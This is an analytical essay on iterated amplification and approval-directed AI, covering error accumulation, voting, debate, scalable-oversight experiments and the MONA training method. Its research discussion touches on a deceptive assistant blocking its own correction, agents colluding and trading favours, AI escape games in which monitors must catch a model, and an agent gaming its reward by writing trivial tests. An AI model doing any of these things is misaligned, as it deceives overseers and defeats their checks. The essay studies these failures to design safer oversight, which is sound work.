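1. A person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years.
2. A person with an IQ of 160 could do in 100 years what the first person does in one.
3. A person with an IQ of 140 could do in 100 years what the second does in one.
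4. A person with an IQ of 120 could do in 100 years what the third does in one.

A person with an IQ of 120 could therefore prove the theorem in

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

Supplying this time would take about 730 billion workers who each last one day. In the ideal doubling scheme, 40 rounds would be enough.

The argument depends on the factor in premises 2 to 4 being finite, but its size hardly matters. If each step down multiplied the time needed by 1,000 instead of 100, the total would be two trillion years, and the doubling scheme would need only ten more rounds. Each of these premises assumes that a less able person can do everything a more able person can do, only more slowly. If some idea requires a person to hold more in mind at once than someone with an IQ of 120 can manage, even with unlimited notes, then no amount of time is enough. Christiano accepts that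 this is true of chimpanzees. The argument therefore assumes that the threshold for universal reasoning lies below an IQ of 120, which is close to what it was supposed to show.

Zhu supports premise 1 by noting that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But those people learned from one another and brought different talents to the work, so their record is weaker evidence of what one person could do alone.

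The argument also describes one person who thinks for two billion years and remembers it all. Christiano limits each worker to a day because training needs many examples of their work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would partly solve his problem. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many there were.

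To bridge this gap, Zhu distinguishes two forms of HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. In the weak form, people can only put questions to those below them and receive answers. In the strong form, they can also talk to each other and write to a shared memory. Asked how people who don't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket, Zhu says this would be difficult for the weak form but possible for the strong one, where the workers would be like ants in a colony, though he admits he is confused about the details. People who behave like ants are hard to distinguish from human transistors, so this answer gains the capability by giving up what Yudkowsky asked for.

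### The demonstrations that Christiano expected

In 2018 Christiano told Yudkowsky's readers that he saw a good chance that people could learn, with moderate training, to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces in a way that didn't look like acting as human transistors. If so, he hoped for good demonstrations "within something like 1-2 years", though he didn't expect them to be complete. For example, a team might only sketch parts of its reasoning, then fill in whichever parts a challenger wanted to examine.

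Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said they hadn't. His group was making reasonable progress on a set of physics questions, which he considered easier than the Hessian-free problem, but the work was going much more slowly than he had hoped. He said the delay had mostly changed his mind about people, institutions and how long it takes to get things done. He invited the reader to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

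Christiano was open about the delay, and a delay doesn't mean the experiment failed. But he had expected people to learn this skill with moderate training, and two years of work on the easier questions hadn't produced a clear demonstration.

### Film reviews and whole books

In their 2018 work, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program to split puzzles into parts. Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied how people solve a problem when each of them sees very little of it.

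In an experiment, Ought (2020) wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought then combined these judgements to decide whether to believe the main claim.

When participants saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When Ought broke the arguments into one or two levels of supporting claims, the combined judgements beat chance across a range of settings. With two levels, participants were also more likely to find at least one doubtful step beneath a false claim. But they disagreed with one another a great deal, and the results depended considerably on how Ought pooled their answers.

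So people who see only fragments can catch some bad arguments. That is useful for oversight, though it is a long way from inventing an algorithm. Christiano thinks the gap between judging and inventing is probably superficial, because a team that can judge arguments will find it much easier to build them together. But in Ought's experiment, the people who wrote the arguments could see the whole problem, and a single person could have read the review and answered the question.

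In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Christiano, trained a model based on GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each small summary without reading the book, which is roughly how Hugh would oversee an agent. Readers who knew the books then rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5% received a six, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% received at least a five.

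Summarizing books in parts worked on texts far longer than the model could take in at once, but most of the summaries were clearly worse than a person's. Books are also unusually easy to divide because they already come in order. Even so, a summary of the second chapter may drop a detail that seems trivial until the ending explains it.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, criticised the whole approach in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). He argues, roughly, that people overestimate how well problems divide because they think of familiar ones, for which somebody has already found a good division, and that finding the division is often most of the work. If he is right, Hugh would need to understand an unfamiliar problem before he could split it up. The experiments so far fit this argument, since OpenAI's researchers decided in advance how to split the books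 and Ought's researchers wrote the arguments themselves. The division may not have to come from one mind, since a team could try many divisions and keep those that work, but nobody in these experiments tried that.

### Teams of models against single models

Language models have since made it easy to assemble teams of agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a lead agent that assigned searches to several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90% on the company's own test. But the team processed nearly four times as much text as the single agent, so much of its advantage may have come from the extra processing.

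Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and four kinds of team the same tools and token budgets (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to add little or do harm once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

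These results support the commenter's worry that the state of a problem may be too large to hand over. When each step changes what the next worker needs to know, messages use up the budget and lose information. But an equal budget is a much stricter test than Christiano needs to pass, because he allows a team to waste enormous amounts of labour if it eventually gets an answer. Zhu's ten-minute scientists had about 42,000 times as much labour as the scientists they were meant to replace. Kim and colleagues' results with small teams show that splitting is often inefficient, but they can't show that some problems can never be split.

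An experiment in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to human transistors. It used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. If each move has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of finishing without a mistake is only about 35%. Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move to work out, had several agents vote on every move, and completed the puzzle without an error.

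Agents that each do a very small part of a very long task can therefore complete it reliably, which answers one old doubt about dividing work so finely. But the researchers told the agents what strategy to follow, so none of them had to find it. An agent asked for only one move also has no reason to look for a better method.

### Workers that last longer than a day

People in the 2018 debate assumed that each worker would be weak and short-lived, an assumption that fits recent models poorly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated that an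 early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

GPT-4 could thus handle only shorter tasks than Zhu's ten-minute scientist, while the best models of 2026 can handle tasks of at least two working days. That is longer than Yudkowsky's workers lived, but shorter than Zhu's week. The models also start out knowing calculus and much else. Wei Dai's translation problem is less severe too, because every copy of a model has all of its skill, so an overseer can give one copy a whole page to translate. Splitting the work loses skill only when a task is too large for a single copy.

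A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working, though. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work, which doesn't require learning what a thousand colleagues found last month. Longer working time also hasn't made agents able to invent. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had six days but stopped looking for new methods on the first day.

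An overseer whose agents can work for two days at a time has far fewer pieces to combine than one whose agents can only work for ten minutes. But she also has to judge much larger pieces, each made up of many steps she didn't see.

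## Whether safety survives combination and repeated training

If Christiano is right, a large team of limited agents can divide up any problem that matters. The team might do harm even if each agent does a small piece of work that its overseer would approve of and none of them wants to harm anyone. Christiano's scheme trains each new agent on the work of such a team, so a fault in one round could also pass into every later one.

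### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, shut in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Because the man still knows no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program isn't the same as understanding.

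Yudkowsky points out that even if the whole Chinese room understands Chinese, the man inside has no influence over its answers. If someone passes in a menu, the room will order a meal, but the man can't make it order the dish he likes. Nor can his kindness affect what the room says. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that an agent's alignment normally applies to the things that the agent understands. When a team understands something that its members don't, he sees no reason to expect the team to inherit their good intentions.

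Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what the team would look like in practice, before distillation turns it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". By his account, Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

Yudkowsky doesn't think it would help to let the workers break the rules when their consciences object. A worker subtracting lists of numbers for Hessian-free optimisation would need to know whether the finished network will diagnose tumours or design a poison, and she can't tell that from the numbers.

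This is a sound argument that good members aren't enough. But it applies most strongly to a team that works like Searle's room, and a team can be quite unlike it. When Hugh asks for the largest risks in the plans for a bridge, he understands the question, the purpose and most of the answers, though he never sees every calculation. Yudkowsky's worry is then about the workers in the middle of the team, who make choices that neither Hugh nor the people doing the arithmetic can see.

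### Where harmful pressure could come from

Christiano replied that he had never claimed that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He expects a team to become misaligned only if something in it selects for bad results, and he wants to build teams in which nothing does. On this view, it doesn't matter that the man in the room is powerless, as long as the rulebook contains nothing he would want to resist.

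One reader of the exchange thought this was wilful blindness. The reader wrote that there is obviously pressure towards misalignment, since even people who work for others often serve themselves instead. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and didn't claim to have done so. He added that human employees have interests that evolution gave them, so they are a bad guide to agents that developers train.

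He also listed pressures that could arise among well-meaning people. They may search for powerful solutions to stay competitive and be unable to keep the search aligned. Ideas may spread through the team because they are good at spreading. A worker may occasionally begin to pursue a harmful end, at random or because of a particular situation. Christiano said he was struggling with these problems but thought there were plausible ways to deal with them.

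The spread of ideas is probably the hardest to prevent, because nobody has to search for anything. Suppose the workers checking the bridge leave notes for whoever takes over the next day. If one writes that the remaining checks are unnecessary, the next worker can finish early, so she copies the claim into her own note. After a month the whole team may believe it, whether or not it was true. Distillation would then train the next agent on the team's work.

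### Companies as a test case

Another reader suggested looking at ordinary companies, which also produce things that no single employee could. This reader thought companies were only moderately misaligned, because executives have a fairly good idea of the whole operation and rely on managers to notice trouble in each department, and because a small group of employees can't do much damage alone. If that is right, an organisation can be far more capable than its members without becoming a Chinese Room.

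Evidence from real companies partly supports each side. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission because they couldn't otherwise meet the sales targets their managers had set. The misconduct had an identifiable cause, as Christiano would expect. But the managers had an ordinary reason for setting the targets, and the practice went on for years.

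Companies are also kept honest by customers who leave, auditors, courts that impose fines, and employees who talk to journalists, whereas a team of copies running on a developer's computers has only its overseer. On the other hand, copies of an agent have no careers or families to favour, unless training has given them something similar. An assistant near the top of Christiano's tree commands an enormous number of assistants below it. A third reader feared that if such an assistant cared even slightly about its own happiness, it might trade favours with the others until the whole organisation was corrupt.

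Large groups of AI agents did take unsanctioned collective action in 2026, but those agents were not approval-bounded.

### AlphaGo and the network with only its own opinion

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano hoped to train agents the way DeepMind trained its Go program. That program uses a 1,600-step search to improve on its first choice of move, and Christiano would use a team in place of the search.

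Every game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, and the team has no equivalent. If the program overrates a position, it will lose games from that position, and training will lower the rating. When a reader pointed this out, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments on small puzzles.

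Yudkowsky's contrasting example is a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 passes. She then runs the original for another 200 passes from that state and trains a network on the result. Yudkowsky assumes that the original can't improve forever by running longer, and the engineer never trains its successors on who won. If the original misjudged a corner as safe, its successors will too, and they will reach the mistake faster. So the engineer is wrong to expect the chain to keep improving because the original played to win.

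Yudkowsky adds that the lack of a score is also what would preserve alignment, because an agent that has only Hugh's opinion to go by has no incentive to please anything except Hugh. If developers also reward it for whether the bridge is still standing in ten years, they return to outcome-based training. The agent can then correct errors that Hugh would never notice, but it also has a reason to get the result by methods he would never accept.

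Developers could use outcomes more sparingly by letting Hugh study the bridges that fell and change how he judges the next design, without rewarding any agent for what happened to its own bridge. This would tie the chain to real-world results to some extent, though slowly, and it wouldn't help with actions whose first failure is fatal.

### Errors that build up over rounds

Christiano's argument is an induction, so it needs every round to preserve safety. If each round does so with probability p, the chance that safety survives n rounds is pⁿ. With p at 99% and 100 rounds,

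0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At that rate, the chance that safety survives falls below one half after 69 rounds. A 90% chance after 100 rounds would require no more than about one failure in every 950 rounds. The ideal doubling scheme needs only 22 rounds to supply the work of 1,000 people over ten years, which would leave an 80% chance at the original rate.

Errors also accumulate inside a round. Suppose Hugh consults ten copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of giving a corrupt answer, and one corrupt answer is enough to spoil his. The team then fails almost 10% of the time. If the next agent learns to fail as often as the team and Hugh consults ten copies of that agent, his conclusion depends on 100 original answers. The chance that they are all sound is again 37%, after only two rounds. Christiano himself warned that a naive version of the scheme could quickly push the probability of failure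 close to 1, even if it started very small.

These sums assume that lost safety never comes back. Christiano's picture of corrigibility as a ravine implies that it often would. Suppose a round has a 1% chance of losing the property and, once it is lost, each later round has a 10% chance of restoring it. After 100 rounds, the chance that the agent has the property is about

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

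Whether mistakes are repaired probably matters more than whether each round of training is 99% or 99.5% safe. Repair likely depends on the kind of mistake. If an assistant has become careless, a careful team can notice and train its successor better. But an assistant that has learned to deceive will be part of the next team and can use its position to prevent the repair, so the chance of repair may be close to zero.

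Assuming a constant 99% is also optimistic because each new agent has more options and harder tasks than the last. To preserve safety, it must behave well in situations that no earlier agent faced.

### Voting, and when it helps

Engineers make unreliable parts into reliable machines by repeating a calculation and taking a vote. Suppose each of five people answers a question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

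10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

The calculation depends on the five making different mistakes. If they are copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single copy. Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose every copy gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and each independently has an eight-in-nine chance of being right on the rest. Each copy still scores 80% overall. A majority of five is then right about 89% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 90%.

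Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that each copy usually gets wrong. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of answering correctly, the majority of five will be right about 6% of the time.

Safety research has the same difficulty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that developers will become overconfident if they treat many research results with shared sources of error as independent. Splitting up the question may not remove the shared error, because some of the pieces still need judgement. For example, someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Present methods depend on one person being able to answer each such question correctly, but experts may disagree on the hard ones. The paper leaves open how often this happens in alignment research.

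### Reliability amplification

Christiano's proposal for reducing random failures, reliability amplification, is a more elaborate vote. Three copies of an agent each propose an action and discuss the proposals. Each copy then marks the ones it approves of, and the team picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose each of the three copies has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. At least two will be corrupt about 0.03% of the time, and exactly one about 2.9% of the time. If the two honest copies can't recognise the corrupt copy's proposal and the team chooses at random, it picks that proposal a third of the time and the failure rate stays at about 1%. If they spot and reject it nine times in ten, the rate falls to about 0.13%. Over 100 rounds with one such decision each, the chance of no failures rises from 37% to 88%.

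Nearly all the benefit of voting comes from the honest copies' ability to recognise each other's good proposals. This is harder than checking whether sums match, since a question may have many acceptable answers. Christiano describes an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. In a long project, once the team adopts one copy's plan, the others also need to understand it well enough to continue if that copy fails.

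Christiano also requires the copies to be about equally able. Even a small chance that one of them is a malicious superintelligence is a problem, because that copy would probably win the discussion against two honest people. Even a corrupt copy that loses the vote may influence which of the honest proposals wins.

Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so each vote makes the team more reliable but less capable, while consulting more copies does the reverse. Christiano hoped that alternating the two steps would improve both reliability and capability, which he thought quite plausible but not certain.

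### Security amplification

Agents can fail under attack as well as at random. An attacker would look for inputs that fool every copy of an agent, and voting can't help with those. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating honestly with the person it is talking to. Christiano aims to combine many agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

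He proposes that no member of the team should see the whole input. If an agent fails whenever it reads some harmless-looking phrase, the team could give each word of a message to a different copy of the agent and let the other copies ask about it, such as whether it is a verb, what it refers to, or whether it reverses the meaning of the sentence. The team might work out what the message means without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would have to get the team itself to produce the phrase while thinking, which should be considerably harder.

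The same trick might protect Hugh from an argument so persuasive that he would believe it even if it were false. He could ask his assistants whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and judge their reports instead of reading the argument himself.

For safety to survive many rounds, each round has to multiply the difficulty of attack. If each round doubles the effort an attacker needs, 20 rounds increase it about a million times, but if each adds only a fixed amount, a clever attacker needs little more effort after 20 rounds than before. Nobody has measured which happens. Christiano later concluded that his original procedure couldn't work by itself, though he still considered the approach plausible.

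Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that agents inherit from people. Weaknesses from training the neural network would remain, and he left those to other methods. A team that works on small pieces also loses any skill that needs the whole text, such as translation. An overseer therefore gives up ability to gain security, and MIRI expects that tradeoff to make the agents useless.

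### Weak overseers and strong agents

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about chains of overseers for years without putting numbers on their claims. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to supply numbers by having language models play games in which one model tries to defeat another's oversight.

They rated each model's skill with Elo scores, the system used in chess. An overseer with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

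1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11. General ability was measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

They then calculated the chance that a chain of oversight would succeed. In the chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. The table gives the chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and developers choose the best number of steps.

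| Game | What the overseer does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

An accuracy of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally became less likely as the final model grew stronger.

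Some results for single steps were better. In debates on one set of questions, more capable debaters were no more successful, and more capable judges were right more often. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their hidden faults worked, not because they concealed them better.

The model behind these figures also shows when many small steps beat one large one. Suppose overseers and opponents both gain a point of skill at the game for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in ability, n the number of steps, and a the overseer's advantage, in points, over an opponent of equal ability. The chance of success is then

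[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

Christiano once told Yudkowsky that before people try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Such small steps help only where catching a fault is easier than hiding it. With a gap of 1,000 Elo points between overseer and AI, and an 800-point advantage for the overseer, oversight succeeds 24% of the time in one step and 86% in six. With no advantage, it succeeds 0.3% of the time in one step and about 0.05% in six.

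This gives a way to measure the advantage that Christiano believes checking has over producing. In the four games, that advantage was too small for a chain to cross even 400 points with much confidence.

Engels and colleagues assumed, though, that the overseer at every step has less general ability than the model it checks, while amplification in his scheme is supposed to make the overseer stronger. Their formula also covers that case. A team 400 points better than its agent would win 91% of the time, which leaves a 39% chance of winning ten rounds in a row. It would need a lead of about 800 points to win 99% of the time. Audits spread over many answers could improve these odds, since a deceptive agent would have to get past all of them.

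The figures are also rough. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, but failures in real chains may depend on one another. They told the models to deceive, and deception learned in training may be very different. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability.

### Students that outgrow their teachers

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which is close to what distillation would do if the overseer became less capable than the model it was training. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as able as GPT-2, using a method that also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The resulting model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people prefer.

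A student can surpass its teacher because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. If the teacher mislabels one review in ten by accident, the student still does best by learning what makes a review positive. But if the teacher always marks sarcastic reviews as positive, the student learns that error as if it were part of the task. Repeated training may therefore remove random errors while passing on every consistent bias.

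In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8. This was a single step between models of similar ability, so it provides little evidence about what 20 such steps would do.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate is another way to help a weak judge. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2023 experiments with people, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many errors in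 those experiments arose because the consultant obscured the evidence.

An approval-bounded agent that explains itself to Hugh resembles the consultant, but it has the further advantage that its answers affect what he asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires a guarantee to hold however the conversation goes, not just for each answer separately.

Debate has a weakness that matters for any scheme that splits up arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a case with 1,000 steps, knowing that the conclusion is false but not where the case goes wrong. The honest debater can't find the bad step either. Each step looks 99.9% certain, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it sound. Yet if the doubts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is

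0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Hugh would face the same problem with a report from his assistants if he checked each piece separately and approved the whole because every piece seemed fine.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator puts a probability on each. The prover can then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If one of the smaller claims is faulty but the prover doesn't know which, it can't tell which estimate to attack, so an honest estimator can win without finding the fault either.

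The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions survive small changes in the estimates. The 1,000-step case isn't stable, because a 0.1% doubt about each step is enough to overturn its conclusion. A true conclusion whose only proof is long and delicate would fail for the same reason. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the work as an analysis of when recursive debate, in which debaters keep splitting a claim into smaller ones, remains sound despite obfuscated arguments. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and it doesn't show how many questions in alignment research have stable arguments.

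According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), experiments in which weak models judge strong ones show that oversight is possible in some conditions but breaks down when the gap in ability becomes too large. Christiano's answer is to keep the gap small or make the judge the stronger one, so these experiments are evidence about what happens if amplification doesn't strengthen the judge enough.

### Whether anyone could prove that a chain is safe

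Christiano hoped that proofs might eventually rule out some failures. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general guarantee is possible for a chain of successively modified agents. A certificate that one agent is safe covers only that agent. Developers need a new certificate each time they change it, and no general method can supply one before the change, when they have to decide whether to allow it. The paper argues that certificates for each stage never add up to a certificate that safety will last. Adding more AI overseers doesn't solve the problem, because they would need certificates too.

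This claim is about general methods, and its practical importance is easy to overstate. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers routinely prove that particular programs will. Christiano only needs a method that works for the agents in his chain, and developers can design those agents to make the proof easier. Still, nobody has come close to such a proof for a large neural network, so for now developers have to rely on tests.

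The paper's point about timing also applies to tests. If the check comes after the change, the new agent acts for a time before anyone has certified it. Developers can avoid this by not using each new agent until its checks are finished, but in a chain of 20 rounds they would have to wait 20 times.

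## How much capability approval costs

A chain of overseers that kept every agent safe would still be no use to Christiano if the agents fell far behind unsafe ones. The alignment tax is researchers' term for the capability, time or money a developer gives up by choosing the safer design. Approval adds to this tax because an agent may pass over a good action when its overseer doesn't see the point of it, and because somebody has to pay for the overseer's judgments.

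### Putting the overseer inside the planner

The first cost comes from seeking approval for each action separately, the feature that is supposed to make approval safe. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares three kinds of agent. A standard reinforcement learner predicts its reward and acts to increase it, so it has a reason to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. A second kind scores each plan by its current goals. Rewriting those goals would score badly, so it leaves them alone. But if the goals refer to how much a person likes the result, it can still score well by manipulating the person. An approval-directed agent avoids this by seeking approval for one action at a time.

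Demski lists two new problems this creates. Developers have to trust a learned model of human judgement and make the agent competitive with systems that plan ahead. A planner can make a move whose value appears only ten steps later. An agent that seeks approval for one action gets credit for that move only if its overseer can see ten steps ahead. Demski leaves both problems open and refers readers to Christiano.

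Byrnes describes the second problem differently in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He estimates that a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and AI would have to do many person-years of work to reduce the danger much. That means billions or trillions of judgements, far too many for real supervisors, so the agent has to consult a learned model of its supervisor. In his nanotechnology example, this model can't evaluate the idea of "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. An agent that sought approval after acting would have less trouble, since the supervisor could look at the finished machine, but it would also have a reason to deceive her.

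### Pride in one's own honesty

Amplification should teach the overseer about resonances before she has to judge them. Byrnes, who rejects IDA, expects agents built that way to contribute about as much as search engines do to the danger from superintelligence or to its solution. But he wants to keep approval, so he looks for an example of it in human psychology.

Byrnes imagines Alex, who takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who also prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise. He could perhaps trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be impressed once the trick had worked. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think if he knew about it now, and he drops it. Byrnes attributes this to a drive he calls Approval Reward, which he believes is innate and gives people a burst of pleasure when they see themselves being the way a person they admire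 would want them to be.

If this is right, approval of the kind Christiano wanted already guides some generally intelligent creatures, so it is compatible with general intelligence. Byrnes doesn't claim much more than that, and writes that he doesn't know whether the human case shows how to trust the learned judge or how to overcome the limits of its knowledge.

One commenter doubted that people are an encouraging precedent, arguing that the cleverest, such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao, tend to go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and seldom into harder-to-check fields such as philosophy or long-term strategy. If the desire for approval keeps them out of those fields, it limits human capability too. Byrnes agreed that this was part of the explanation, but thought that such people also enjoy thinking about numbers.

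He also replied that the admired person need not be able to supervise the work. A string theorist might try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. This suggests a kind of approval that limits capability much less, in which the imagined overseer judges whether a plan is honest and the agent judges whether the physics is right. The overseer would not need to understand the resonances, but she also couldn't tell whether a machine that used them was dangerous. Her safety would depend on the agent noticing the danger and telling her. Such an agent is no longer approval-bounded in the strict sense, and MIRI's doubts about trained honesty fully apply to it.

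The first commenter also worried that nothing in the arrangement corrects the imagined judge if it is wrong about what is good. They added that if people behave well partly because their intelligence is limited, a safe design that depends on limiting intelligence won't last, because somebody will copy the design without the limit.

Another commenter proposed rewarding the AI when its simulated supervisor understands its explanations. The AI must have built a concept like plasma flux resonances out of simpler ones, so it could take the supervisor through the same steps. If it can't, the concept may be nonsense and she should reject the plan. This seems reasonable for an idea a few steps beyond what she knows. But Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century engineer would need to learn several centuries of physics before he understood the air conditioner, and an agent that has to teach its supervisor the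 background to every plan will be slow.

### Why approval can beat imitation

Christiano was more optimistic. In an earlier online discussion, he wrote that he didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage compared with an ordinary reinforcement learner, though he thought an imitator would be, by default. He also thought overseeing the agent while it worked might be acceptable if it added less than 1% to the cost.

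Approval has an advantage over imitation because people can often recognise a better action than the one they would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let V(s′) be the total reward an expert would expect to collect if she took over in situation s′. An agent in situation s chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + V(s′),

where s′ is the situation that the action leads to. In every situation, this agent will collect at least as much reward on average as the expert herself.

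Suppose the agent's overseer starts every refund claim with an email, out of habit, and gets her money back 60% of the time. If she stopped to think, she would estimate her chances after a phone call at 80%. A perfect imitator would write the email, but the agent makes the call because she would rate it higher. It can improve on her habits at each later step too, so it may do better than 80%.

The theorem assumes that the expert's estimates are exact. A second theorem shows that, in the ideal case where the ratings reflect how the best possible player would do from each situation, the agent plays as well as that player. But an overseer who could rate actions that accurately would hardly need the agent to tell her what to do. How much approval improves on imitation therefore depends on the overseer's foresight.

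### Two steps, scored two ways

Farquhar and colleagues published a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. In a two-step task, ordinary training scores the agent's first step by the rewards for both steps, while MONA replaces the second step's reward with the overseer's forecast.

In their programming task, the agent first writes tests and then a program. A language model rates the tests, and this rating is the approval. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, and the approval counts a tenth as much as this reward. The table uses that weight with invented scores, does not discount the second reward, and omits some small penalties.

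| Tests the agent writes | Weighted rating of the tests | Share of tests passed | Total under ordinary training | First-step score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests, and would do so even if the rater gave them zero, since 1.00 is still more than 0.69. MONA favors the thorough tests by 0.01, even though the rater never noticed that the trivial ones were a trick, because the rater only has to rate the trivial tests slightly lower.

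Daniel Filan asked what happens if the rater scores trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, since trivial tests are correct and easy to write. David Lindner, who helped design MONA, said that training would then not push the agent toward either kind, and that he would expect it to keep its initial habit of writing normal tests. He thought the rater did favour thorough tests a little, though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never ran the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness. Lindner thinks a rater with a rough sense that something looks odd is a fair model of a human rater.

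### What the agents scored

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards, so any difference came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. In two of their three settings, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model.

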